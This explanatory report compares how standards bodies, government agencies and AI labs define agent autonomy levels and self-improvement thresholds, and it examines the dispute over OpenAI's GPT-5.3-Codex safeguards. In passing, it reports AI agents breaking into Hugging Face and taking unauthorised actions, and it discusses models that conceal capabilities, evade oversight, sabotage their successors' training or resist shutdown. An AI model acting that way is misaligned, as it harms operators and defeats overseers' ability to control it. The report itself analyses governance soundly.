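ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international AI vocabulary, has a clause on autonomy and automation. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists the clause's six levels.

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| No automation | An operator does all the controlling |
| Assistance | An operator gets some help from the system |
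| Partial automation | Certain sub-functions run by themselves, but an external agent stays in control |
| Conditional automation | The system does a specific job in a sustained way, with an external agent ready to take over |
| High automation | Parts of the mission need no outside intervention |
| Full automation | The whole mission can go ahead with no outside intervention |

The names are almost the same as those SAE used for its driving levels until the 2026 edition. They describe automation, which ISO/IEC define as working without human intervention "under specified conditions". The standard counts a system as autonomous only if it can change its own goal or domain of use, so a coding agent that fixed every bug on a list without supervision could be fully automated without being autonomous.

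ISO/IEC also define an AI agent as an automated entity that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of its goals. The definition is broad enough to cover both a robot vacuum cleaner and Northgate's product. The committee published it in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so it's not surprising that it includes nothing specific to language models that use tools.

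The levels are hard to apply to such a product. "High automation" fits Northgate's original agent because it does everything up to the merge without intervention, but "conditional automation" arguably fits too if the developer is ready to take over. "High automation" fits just as well after the bank stops requiring permission, if the agent still asks for help when it is stuck. None of the six descriptions covers approvals or vetoes, which Sheridan and Verplank included in 1978, so removing the bank's last check might not change the level.

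The supervisor also doesn't have to be human. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* treats the degree of supervision as independent of who or what supervises, and gives the example of a simple rule-based program that assists an autonomous system. Two vendors could therefore both sell "conditional automation" even if one uses an on-call engineer as the supervisor and the other uses a script.

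The AI subcommittee SC 42 wrote the vocabulary with the help of national standards bodies. Britain took part through committee ART/1. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), anyone can ask the committee's manager which organisations it represents. Vendors are normally less open about their own scales, though a list of members doesn't show who argued for which definition. The text became a European standard in June 2023, and BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) is the British edition of that version.

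ISO/IEC hope shared categories will help people compare products and choose a suitable one. This seems optimistic for autonomy, since vendors assign the levels themselves and two vendors could honestly choose "high automation" for products that need very different amounts of supervision.

### Is ISO working on levels for agents?

SC 42 belongs to a larger joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, which met in São Paulo in May 2026. The 25 participating members listed for the meeting included the United States, China, Britain, Germany and Singapore. The main outcomes that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) reported included plans for work on the metaverse, chips modelled on the brain and software that uses fewer resources, but nothing on AI agents. SC 42 could still be working on agents under its own programme, but the parent committee evidently had other priorities. JTC 1 also decided to survey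 its members over the summer about what to standardise next, so any country that wanted autonomy levels for agents could propose them.

ISO can produce levels when the machines are familiar. ISO (2025) published a taxonomy of "levels of automation and autonomy" for earth-moving machinery, which an earlier ISO standard had already defined. Like J3016, the taxonomy defines terms and sets no requirements.

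A committee on AI agents would first have to settle what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent quote a 2026 textbook that describes agents as software entities that can perceive, make decisions autonomously and perform "network optimization". A research article from the same year describes them as autonomous systems that complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. Northgate's agent works alone, so it would not meet the second definition, and a committee that adopted that definition would exclude a large share of the products people now call agents.

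### NIST's initiative leaves the standards to industry

NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The part of NIST in charge was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which had earlier been the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into three pillars:

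- industry-led standards for agents, and American leadership in international standards bodies;
- open-source protocols, which let agents and other software work together;
- research on the security and identity of agents.

Neither the announcement nor the initiative's own page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), sets out levels of autonomy.

The first pillar matters most to who defines the tiers, because NIST plans to leave the writing of standards to others. It will hold meetings, look for gaps and publish voluntary guidelines "to inform industry-led standardization". If this process produces an American scale for agents, engineers from the companies that sell agents will probably write much of it, as car industry engineers did with J3016. The standards body's tiers would then be partly the work of vendors too, though of several vendors rather than one.

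NIST also says it wants to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" and have people adopt agents with confidence. Strict definitions could serve these aims, since a bank might adopt agents faster if it trusted their labels. But given these aims, NIST would find it awkward to define a level that kept popular products out of regulated industries.

The third pillar could later help with checking labels. NIST plans security evaluations that would inform protocol design and "consumer comparison". A buyer could use the results to compare how well two agents resist attack, but would still need another way to compare how much supervision they require.

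### What NIST has published since

NIST began by asking for comments. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes NIST's request, open until 9 March, for information on how to measure and improve the security of agents. A separate paper on identity and authorisation was open for comment until 2 April. NIST also planned listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular industries.

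Two blog posts on identity followed. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth and three co-authors continued the series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much a model improves what a person can do, so the draft concerns capability rather than how far a system acts alone.

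On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's CAISI has accordingly been renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new term could mislead people reading about autonomy levels, because an "SI agent" sounds more advanced than an AI agent but is not.

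*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives the fullest official American definition of an agent, and it uses the new term. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency and CISA, the national cybersecurity agency. It defines SI agents as systems that take in information from their surroundings and act on their own to reach a goal they have been given. Northgate's bug-fixing program and a research agent that runs for a week both qualify.

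The three agencies address their ten voluntary practices mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision". That phrase works as an informal threshold, and each developer has to judge for itself whether its work crosses the threshold. A company whose staff approve actions without reading them could say that its supervision isn't limited.

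The definition of an incident also depends partly on the organisation running the agent. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A major change that Northgate's agent merges without asking could well be an incident if the bank requires approval for merges, but it is ordinary work if the bank has switched that requirement off. The agencies reduce this dependence by including implicit policies, so the bank couldn't excuse an agent that deleted its customer records on the grounds that no written rule forbade it.

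The agencies also tell developers to grade their own incidents by setting criteria and a severity score, though they list severity scoring as an area for future work. But they advise developers to work with independent external auditors and evaluators, and one of the ten practices is to notify the government. A developer who followed all of this would face more outside scrutiny than most autonomy scales provide for, even if its agent had no assigned autonomy level.

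### Britain's three kinds of oversight

The NCSC has come closest to defining a government scale for the autonomy of agents. It published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Under the advice, an organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains the NCSC's three terms. A "human-in-the-loop" agent only makes suggestions, which a human acts on. A "human-on-the-loop" agent acts with a human approving each step, and a "human-out-of-the-loop" agent acts entirely alone.

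Northgate's original agent falls between the last two groups because it takes many steps without approval and then needs permission for one. The three groups are still useful to a bank deciding whether an agent should act at all, and they are easier to remember than eight dimensions on a radar chart.

Terms for human oversight don't have fixed meanings. Many engineers would say that a human who approves each step is *in* the loop, and that a human *on* the loop only watches and can step in. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a German assessment catalogue, uses four levels. It puts a system that needs confirmation before each further action under "human control", and "human-in-the-loop" is the next level up. A buyer who asks for a human in the loop should say what the human is supposed to do.

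The German catalogue goes further than the NCSC on assigning a level. It requires the developer to document the chosen level, what it means in practice for the application and why it is appropriate, which gives an assessor something specific to dispute. The explanation is necessary because systems at the same level can carry very different risks. The catalogue's examples of the top level are high-frequency trading and robot vacuum cleaners. Both run without a human, but a faulty trading system can lose a lot of money before anyone notices.

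In Britain, the organisation that builds or runs an agent decides which group it belongs to. The resulting advice is that the more freely an agent acts, the stronger the controls around it should be. The NCSC doesn't want organisations to depend on the model's own safety features, which it says "can be bypassed".

The NCSC does use numbered levels, but for network access. At Level 1, an agent can reach the whole internet. At Level 2, it can reach only approved destinations, and at Level 3 only the service that runs its AI model. At Level 4, the model runs inside the agent's closed environment, and the agent can reach nothing outside it. A higher level therefore means a more restricted agent, the opposite of most autonomy scales. Northgate could truthfully market the same product as Level 4 on Feng's scale, where the user only approves, and Level 1 on the NCSC's.

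Heaton suggests that buyers ask suppliers which network level a product runs at. This is better than asking for its autonomy level, because a buyer can check the answer without knowing what the designer intended. The buyer can tell the agent to open a website that isn't on the approved list and see what happens.

All of this may change soon. According to DIGIT, the NCSC is working on formal guidance to replace the interim advice and expects effective practice to change as the technology and evidence develop. Northgate would therefore be unwise to print "human-on-the-loop, as defined by the NCSC" on its packaging yet.

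### Raising autonomy in stages

The NCSC had already worked on agents with five other agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. Their joint guidance of 1 May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, also advises organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping a process that has little value. Under the guidance, organisations that do want agents should introduce them gradually and keep them to low-risk tasks. ASD's ACSC, the Australian partner, summarises the advice the same way. *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, recommends increasing an agent's access or autonomy in phases.

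A bank can follow this advice without a shared scale. It might let Northgate's agent work on an internal canteen website for three months with every merge approved, then drop the approvals there, and only later let the agent work on payments. At each stage, the bank compares the agent with its own earlier settings. The bank needs a shared scale to compare Northgate with a competitor, and a regulator needs one to compare the bank with other banks.

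Singapore takes a similar approach. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The authority advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and to define when a human must approve the agent's actions. The organisation deploying the agent therefore decides when approval is needed.

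CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security* reports that the NCSC's guidance in May referred organisations to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on securing AI. The newsletter lists recommendations such as restricting what an agent can reach, using secure default settings and watching for unusual activity across connected systems. These apply whether or not anyone has rated the agent's autonomy.

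### Why security and identity came first

The agencies give several reasons for working on security and identity, but these aren't reasons to leave autonomy levels until later. One reason is commercial. In its launch announcement, NIST noted that agents are only as useful as their ability to work with outside systems and internal data, and warned that adoption could stall without confidence in their reliability. A company won't give an agent access to its email or code if it can't control what the agent does there.

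Another reason is that incidents had already occurred. The NCSC wrote its August advice in response to them, and NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A developer can act on that warning today by restricting an agent's network access, but moving the agent from Level 3 to Level 4 on an autonomy scale would not stop it from exploiting a vulnerability.

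Security specialists also had more existing work to build on. The three American agencies based their ten practices on NIST's cybersecurity framework and incident guidance, and they cite specific controls throughout. The principle that a user should have only the access a job requires is decades old, and it applies to agents with little change. An autonomy scale for agents can draw on J3016 and on Sheridan and Verplank, but neither was written for software that can acquire a new tool in the middle of a job.

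Agents may need their own identities before anyone can verify their autonomy levels. The NCSC recommends that every agent have its own account, partly so that an organisation can tell which agent did what and switch off the right one. Suppose the bank runs three agents through one developer's login, and only one of them has permission to merge without approval. When an unapproved change appears in the payment system, the log shows the developer's name, so the bank can't tell whether the agent with permission made the change or one of the others exceeded its level.

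## How do AI labs define autonomy thresholds in their own safety frameworks?

While standards bodies and governments concentrated on security and identity, the leading AI developers wrote their own definitions of dangerous autonomy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with thresholds for AI that does AI research. They single out AI research because a model that helps build better models could make every other danger arrive sooner and leave people less time to prepare.

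Each company defines its own thresholds, decides when it has crossed one and chooses the safeguards that follow. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but the companies still write the thresholds.

### Anthropic: replacing the researchers or doubling the pace

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. The company can reach the threshold in either of two ways.

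One of Anthropic's autonomy criteria is substitution, which requires models that can completely replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The other is acceleration, which requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce even greater acceleration.

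"Double" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Gains multiply from year to year, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because progress wouldn't necessarily double with it; a team that writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

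In July, Anthropic also excluded one case from the threshold. If difficulties in human research would have halved the pace of progress but AI kept it at its usual rate, the threshold would not apply, even though AI would be responsible for half the progress. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

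The word "expect" has already affected how Anthropic applied the threshold. On 9 November 2026, the company said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

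Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe more likely. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic thinks the first examples will probably be inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

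### OpenAI: an assistant for everyone, then a fivefold pace

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, but was still using it in September to classify a new model, Astra.

OpenAI has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI defines in either of two ways. The first is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The second is an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), at a pace sustained for several months.

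"Superhuman" is the weakest term here. Models already beat people at some narrow research tasks, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling such models from a superhuman scientist. The fivefold pace is much clearer, but OpenAI could confirm it only after months of extremely fast progress, when a warning would be least useful.

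OpenAI lists several other abilities as "research" categories, including a model's ability to conceal what it can do, copy itself or prevent a shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, is also a research category. These categories have no High or Critical level, so the framework sets no threshold for the category that names autonomy most directly.

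Autonomous action does count in OpenAI's cybersecurity category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's own wording is stricter, describing a model that develops such exploits "without human intervention". Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in any category.

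### Google DeepMind: acceleration, automation and stealth

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" if someone has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches "automation level 1" if it could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" working to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable cost.

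"Any team" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the model must be able to replace whichever team one picks. But a strict reader could say that a model crosses the threshold once it can replace a single small team, such as one that only tunes training settings. A model could do that years before it could replace whichever team one picks.

A lower level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its own deployment and can evade basic oversight so well that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. This is a sensible burden of proof because doubt is enough to trigger the extra checks.

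For most dangers, Google DeepMind relies on "early warning evaluations", tests designed to show that a model is getting close to a threshold. It tries to test conservatively, because criminals or foreign governments might work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. It doesn't expect anyone to work harder than Google at using AI for AI research, so for the two research thresholds it may also look at how much its own work has sped up. That is reasonable, but nobody outside Google can see most of the evidence for this speedup.

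xAI's August 2025 framework instead based its threshold for loss-of-control risk on how often a model lies. xAI would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. Outsiders can run MASK themselves, so this threshold is far easier to check than Google DeepMind's. But a model that lied 40% of the time would pass, and MASK doesn't measure how much a model can do by itself.

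### Numbers, comparisons and undefined terms

| Company | Numbers | Comparisons with staff or past progress | Undefined terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Double the rate of progress; up to five times the cost; at least three model generations | All its research scientists and engineers; progress without significant help from AI | "Significant" contributions from AI; "substantially attributable"; "moderate capacity" |
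| OpenAI | One fifth of the time | A mid-career research engineer; its researchers in 2024; progress in 2024 | "Superhuman"; "several months" |
| Google DeepMind | None | A team of Google researchers; historical rates of progress | "Substantially accelerating"; "approximately comparable" costs; "basic" oversight |

Anthropic's threshold is the most precise of the three, but it is still hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving and estimated that the pace had about doubled on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR's baseline was not exactly the one in Anthropic's policy,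 but an analyst could defend any figure in that range, above or below Anthropic's threshold of 2.

Thresholds that compare models with staff have a different problem because they move when the staff change. If Anthropic hires better researchers, its models must improve further to replace them. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed 2024 baseline, though its researchers will find it harder each year to remember how productive they were without today's tools.

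### One model judged by three companies

Suppose each company has built the same model, called Heron, and used it for a year. Heron can write, run and debug experiments for days at a time, and researchers find it as useful as a very good mid-career engineer. It can't choose a research question, so every team still needs its people. Before Heron, each company's annual progress was ninefold, as in Anthropic's example. Now it is 27-fold, which is one and a half times as fast, because the same gain would have taken a year and a half at the old rate (9^1.5 = 27). Everyone agrees that Heron caused the increase.

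Under OpenAI's framework, Heron crosses the High threshold because it has in effect given every researcher an engineer, but it is far from Critical. Under Anthropic's framework, Heron crosses no threshold as long as the company expects the rate to stay at 1.5. If Anthropic's forecasters expect the next version to raise the rate to 2 and the acceleration to continue, the threshold is met, even though Heron itself hasn't changed. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the result depends on whether 50% faster counts as "substantially" faster, and two managers could honestly disagree about that.

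Now suppose an upgrade lets Heron do every researcher's job at each company, for four times what the staff cost. Heron would meet Anthropic's substitution test as soon as Anthropic establishes this, because the test allows up to five times the cost. Google DeepMind could say that Heron has not reached automation level 1, since four times the cost isn't "approximately comparable". OpenAI would have to decide whether a model that only matches its scientists is superhuman.

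The companies' most demanding tests of pace also differ widely. If the normal gain is ninefold a year, Anthropic's doubled pace would produce an 81-fold gain in a year, while OpenAI's fivefold pace would produce a gain of about 59,000-fold if it lasted the whole year.

### Who decides, and what follows

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
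| Research thresholds | Replace all research staff, or double the pace of progress | High: an engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: full automation | Substantial acceleration; full automation of a team's work |
| Evidence | Company's overall judgement, with no fixed test | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Early-warning tests and the company's own rate of progress |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An unnamed "governance function" |
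| Main safeguards | Logging and monitoring of AI development, security research, alignment checks | High: stronger security. Critical: safeguards during development too | Recommended security levels, plus a written safety case before risky uses |
| Outside review | Required in some cases | No standing requirement for self-improvement | Experts "as needed" |

Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the framework, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Both bodies must also approve the decision if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its competitors are just as dangerous.

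At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Google DeepMind writes only that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization". The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin. That criticism is fair, since an employee who thought a model had crossed a threshold couldn't learn from the section whom to tell.

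The safeguards are mostly conditional commitments. Once Anthropic meets its research threshold, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including security that can resist leading states and controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its closest rivals have better protections.

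Google DeepMind recommends level 3 on the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale for a model that has accelerated research, and level 4 for one that can automate it. The company may accept a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. It requires safeguards against misbehaviour only before an external release or a "high-risk" internal use, not before further development.

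OpenAI is stricter about development, at least on paper, because it requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level while the model is still being built. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework did not specify what those safeguards would be.

OpenAI had to work out some of its cybersecurity thresholds in the summer of 2026. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and then began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It would probably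 have had to make some of these changes after the break-in anyway, but the monitoring rule for Astra followed directly from the threshold.

### What outsiders get to review

Anthropic's promise of outside review is the most detailed. Reviewers see an almost complete version of its regular Risk Report and publish their opinion of the report's reasoning and redactions, ideally within 30 days. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust has to approve them. But their opinion doesn't bind the chief executive, who makes the final decision.

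Anthropic must arrange a review if a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to assess the risk. Anthropic also judges whether these conditions are met, although the trust can demand a review too. Read literally, the first condition may not be met even now, because Anthropic says the company has met the threshold but has not said that any particular model has. Elsewhere, the policy lists outside review among Anthropic's plans for a company that has met the threshold, so it would look very odd if Anthropic refused one because of the narrower wording.

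METR had access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that OpenAI reported external evaluations of GPT-5.5's biological and cybersecurity risks but none of self-improvement. The paper calls for independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold. That would be harder than testing for weapons knowledge, because the High threshold depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, and outsiders would need to watch them work or see the company's records.

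The companies also differ in whether they assess models that are never released. Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment only before a model's first external release, and otherwise runs its checks "as appropriate". For AI research, this is too late, since a model can accelerate Google's own work for months before its release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which must cover any internal model that the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

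### A threshold is not an autonomy level

These thresholds mostly rate what a model could do, so the bank can learn almost nothing from them about how much supervision a product needs. Northgate could build its coding agent on a model that has crossed OpenAI's High threshold and still make the agent ask for approval before every merge. It could also build the agent on a much weaker model and let it run unattended, which would put the agent at Level 5 on Feng's scale even though the model is far below the labs' thresholds.

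Design intent also matters less for these thresholds than for SAE's driving levels. A lab that trained a model only to write advertisements would still have to consider whether the model could do AI research.

However, some of the thresholds depend on how people use a model. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only after someone has used the model to speed up research, so a model that could do so but hasn't been used that way hasn't reached it. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on a system's access and how much people rely on it. If Anthropic cut off a model's access to its training systems, the model might fall below that threshold even if its abilities stayed the same, much as the bank can change the autonomy level of Northgate's agent by changing its settings.

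### When a single click decides the result

Feng and colleagues object to thresholds based only on whether a model can complete a task by itself, because an agent that needs one click of approval falls below such a threshold but is nearly as dangerous as one that needs none.

A research version of the test shows the distortion. Suppose a lab gives two agents 100 week-long projects each. One finishes 60 without help. The other stops in every project to ask whether it may use more computing power, and finishes 60 if someone clicks "yes". The agents score 60% and 0% without these approvals, but both score 60% with them. The approvals take one person a few minutes in total, across 100 weeks of work.

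This objection applies to Anthropic's substitution test and to Google DeepMind's automation level, because both require a model to take over the work *fully*. It applies much less to the thresholds based on pace. If the pace of AI progress doubles, Anthropic has met its threshold even if its researchers approved every experiment. Under OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, a human is still in charge. The objection does apply to OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, because an agent that needed one approval would not be working "without human intervention".

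A competent tester can also remove the simplest obstacles. Google DeepMind tries to give models suitable supporting software during its evaluations, and a short script that answers "yes" to every request would let the failing agent pass. But the script can't supply a password or correct a mistaken assumption behind an agent's experiment.

How much an approval requirement matters also depends on who gives the approval. A criminal who wants to break into a company will approve everything, so for misuse, an agent that has to ask is about as dangerous as one that doesn't. If the worry is that a model might sabotage its developer, the agent that has to ask is safer, because an employee who reads each request could stop the sabotage.

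Feng and colleagues propose measuring the least user involvement an agent needs to succeed. An agent that needs one click a week would then score very differently from one that needs a scientist's advice every hour, although both would fail a test of unaided work.

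## Do self-defined thresholds give labs room to suit themselves?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each write their own thresholds and decide when they have crossed one, so critics suspect that some of the vague wording is deliberate. The charge is strategic ambiguity, which means vagueness that an author keeps because it leaves a choice of readings open. It rests on four premises:

1. The wording allows two readings with different results.
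2. The company chooses the reading, or can revise the text.
3. The choice helped the company at the time.
4. Clearer wording was available.

The first three premises are true of many honest companies. Suppose Northgate promises that its coding agent will ask before making "significant" changes. If Northgate had no customers when it wrote this, it may not have known which changes would matter to them. But if its engineers had drafted a list of such changes and a manager deleted it, Northgate kept the promise vague on purpose, and only the fourth premise distinguishes this case from the first.

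Outsiders rarely see deleted drafts, but they can check whether anyone had warned the company about the wording, whether it used clearer words elsewhere, and whether it corrected the text once it knew about the problem. A company that had been warned, had used clearer words elsewhere, and still didn't correct the text might only be careless, but that would be harder to believe.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

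In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, a High rating in that category calls for safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by OpenAI's own staff. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need these safeguards because the model had not shown "long-range autonomy".

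The disagreement is about one row of a table. In the column on risks, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its technical restrictions could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column lists the required safeguards and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both abilities.

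The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore a new California law that makes such frameworks binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

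OpenAI's reading is possible, but the stricter one fits the text better. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. That claim would appear in a safeguards report, which suggests that OpenAI still had to write one and argue the point there. If a lack of autonomy removed the requirement, the claim would have little use. In OpenAI's favour, the column on risks explains what the safeguards are for, and a model that can't work alone for long poses less of that risk.

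Calvin goes too far in denying any ambiguity. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called the framework unclear on this point. Its author thought High cyber capability would "probably" require the misalignment safeguards, but also that long-range autonomy might be what triggered them. This supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was confusing, but it also means the confusion was public knowledge long before OpenAI said it had "recently realized" it.

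The looser reading spared OpenAI from having to either improve its safeguards or restrict its own engineers' use of its best coding model. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only asynchronously, so it could not block an action before it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

### Two burdens of proof for one model

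OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model was at that level. But for long-range autonomy, it withheld the safeguards because it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the ability. Under the standard it used for cybersecurity, OpenAI would have needed to rule out that ability before withholding the safeguards.

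OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes no score or length of time, and the company admitted in the system card that it lacked robust tests. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models work on a computer's command line.

The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the security company Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which required planning and recovery from errors. An honest expert could have doubted that the model had long-range autonomy, but it is much harder to see how one could have ruled it out.

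The Midas Project similarly argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for autonomous work. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had reportedly worked on their own for days to break into Hugging Face, the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI partly answered in August, saying it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all such training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in.

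OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the column on safeguards. It wrote nearly that in February's system card and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions, but in September it was still using the April 2025 text to classify Astra. OpenAI gained little from keeping the old text, because it had already announced how it interpreted it.

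Carelessness explains the original drafting better than strategy does. The 2025 framework was the first in which OpenAI gave real attention to misaligned models inside the company, and even the April 2025 critique called this "much better" than the old version. A company that wanted to avoid the requirement could have left it out. The February decision is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew about both readings and chose the one its existing monitoring could satisfy.

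### What OpenAI changed in 2025

The problem with long-range autonomy began when OpenAI revised its framework. The first version had a category called "Model Autonomy". Version 2 split it up, keeping thresholds for AI self-improvement but moving long-range autonomy to the "research" categories, which have no thresholds. OpenAI explained that the threat models for long-range autonomy were not mature enough for full tracking. The reason was candid, but it fits badly with OpenAI's later reading, under which a required safeguard depends on an ability that OpenAI had said it couldn't yet track properly.

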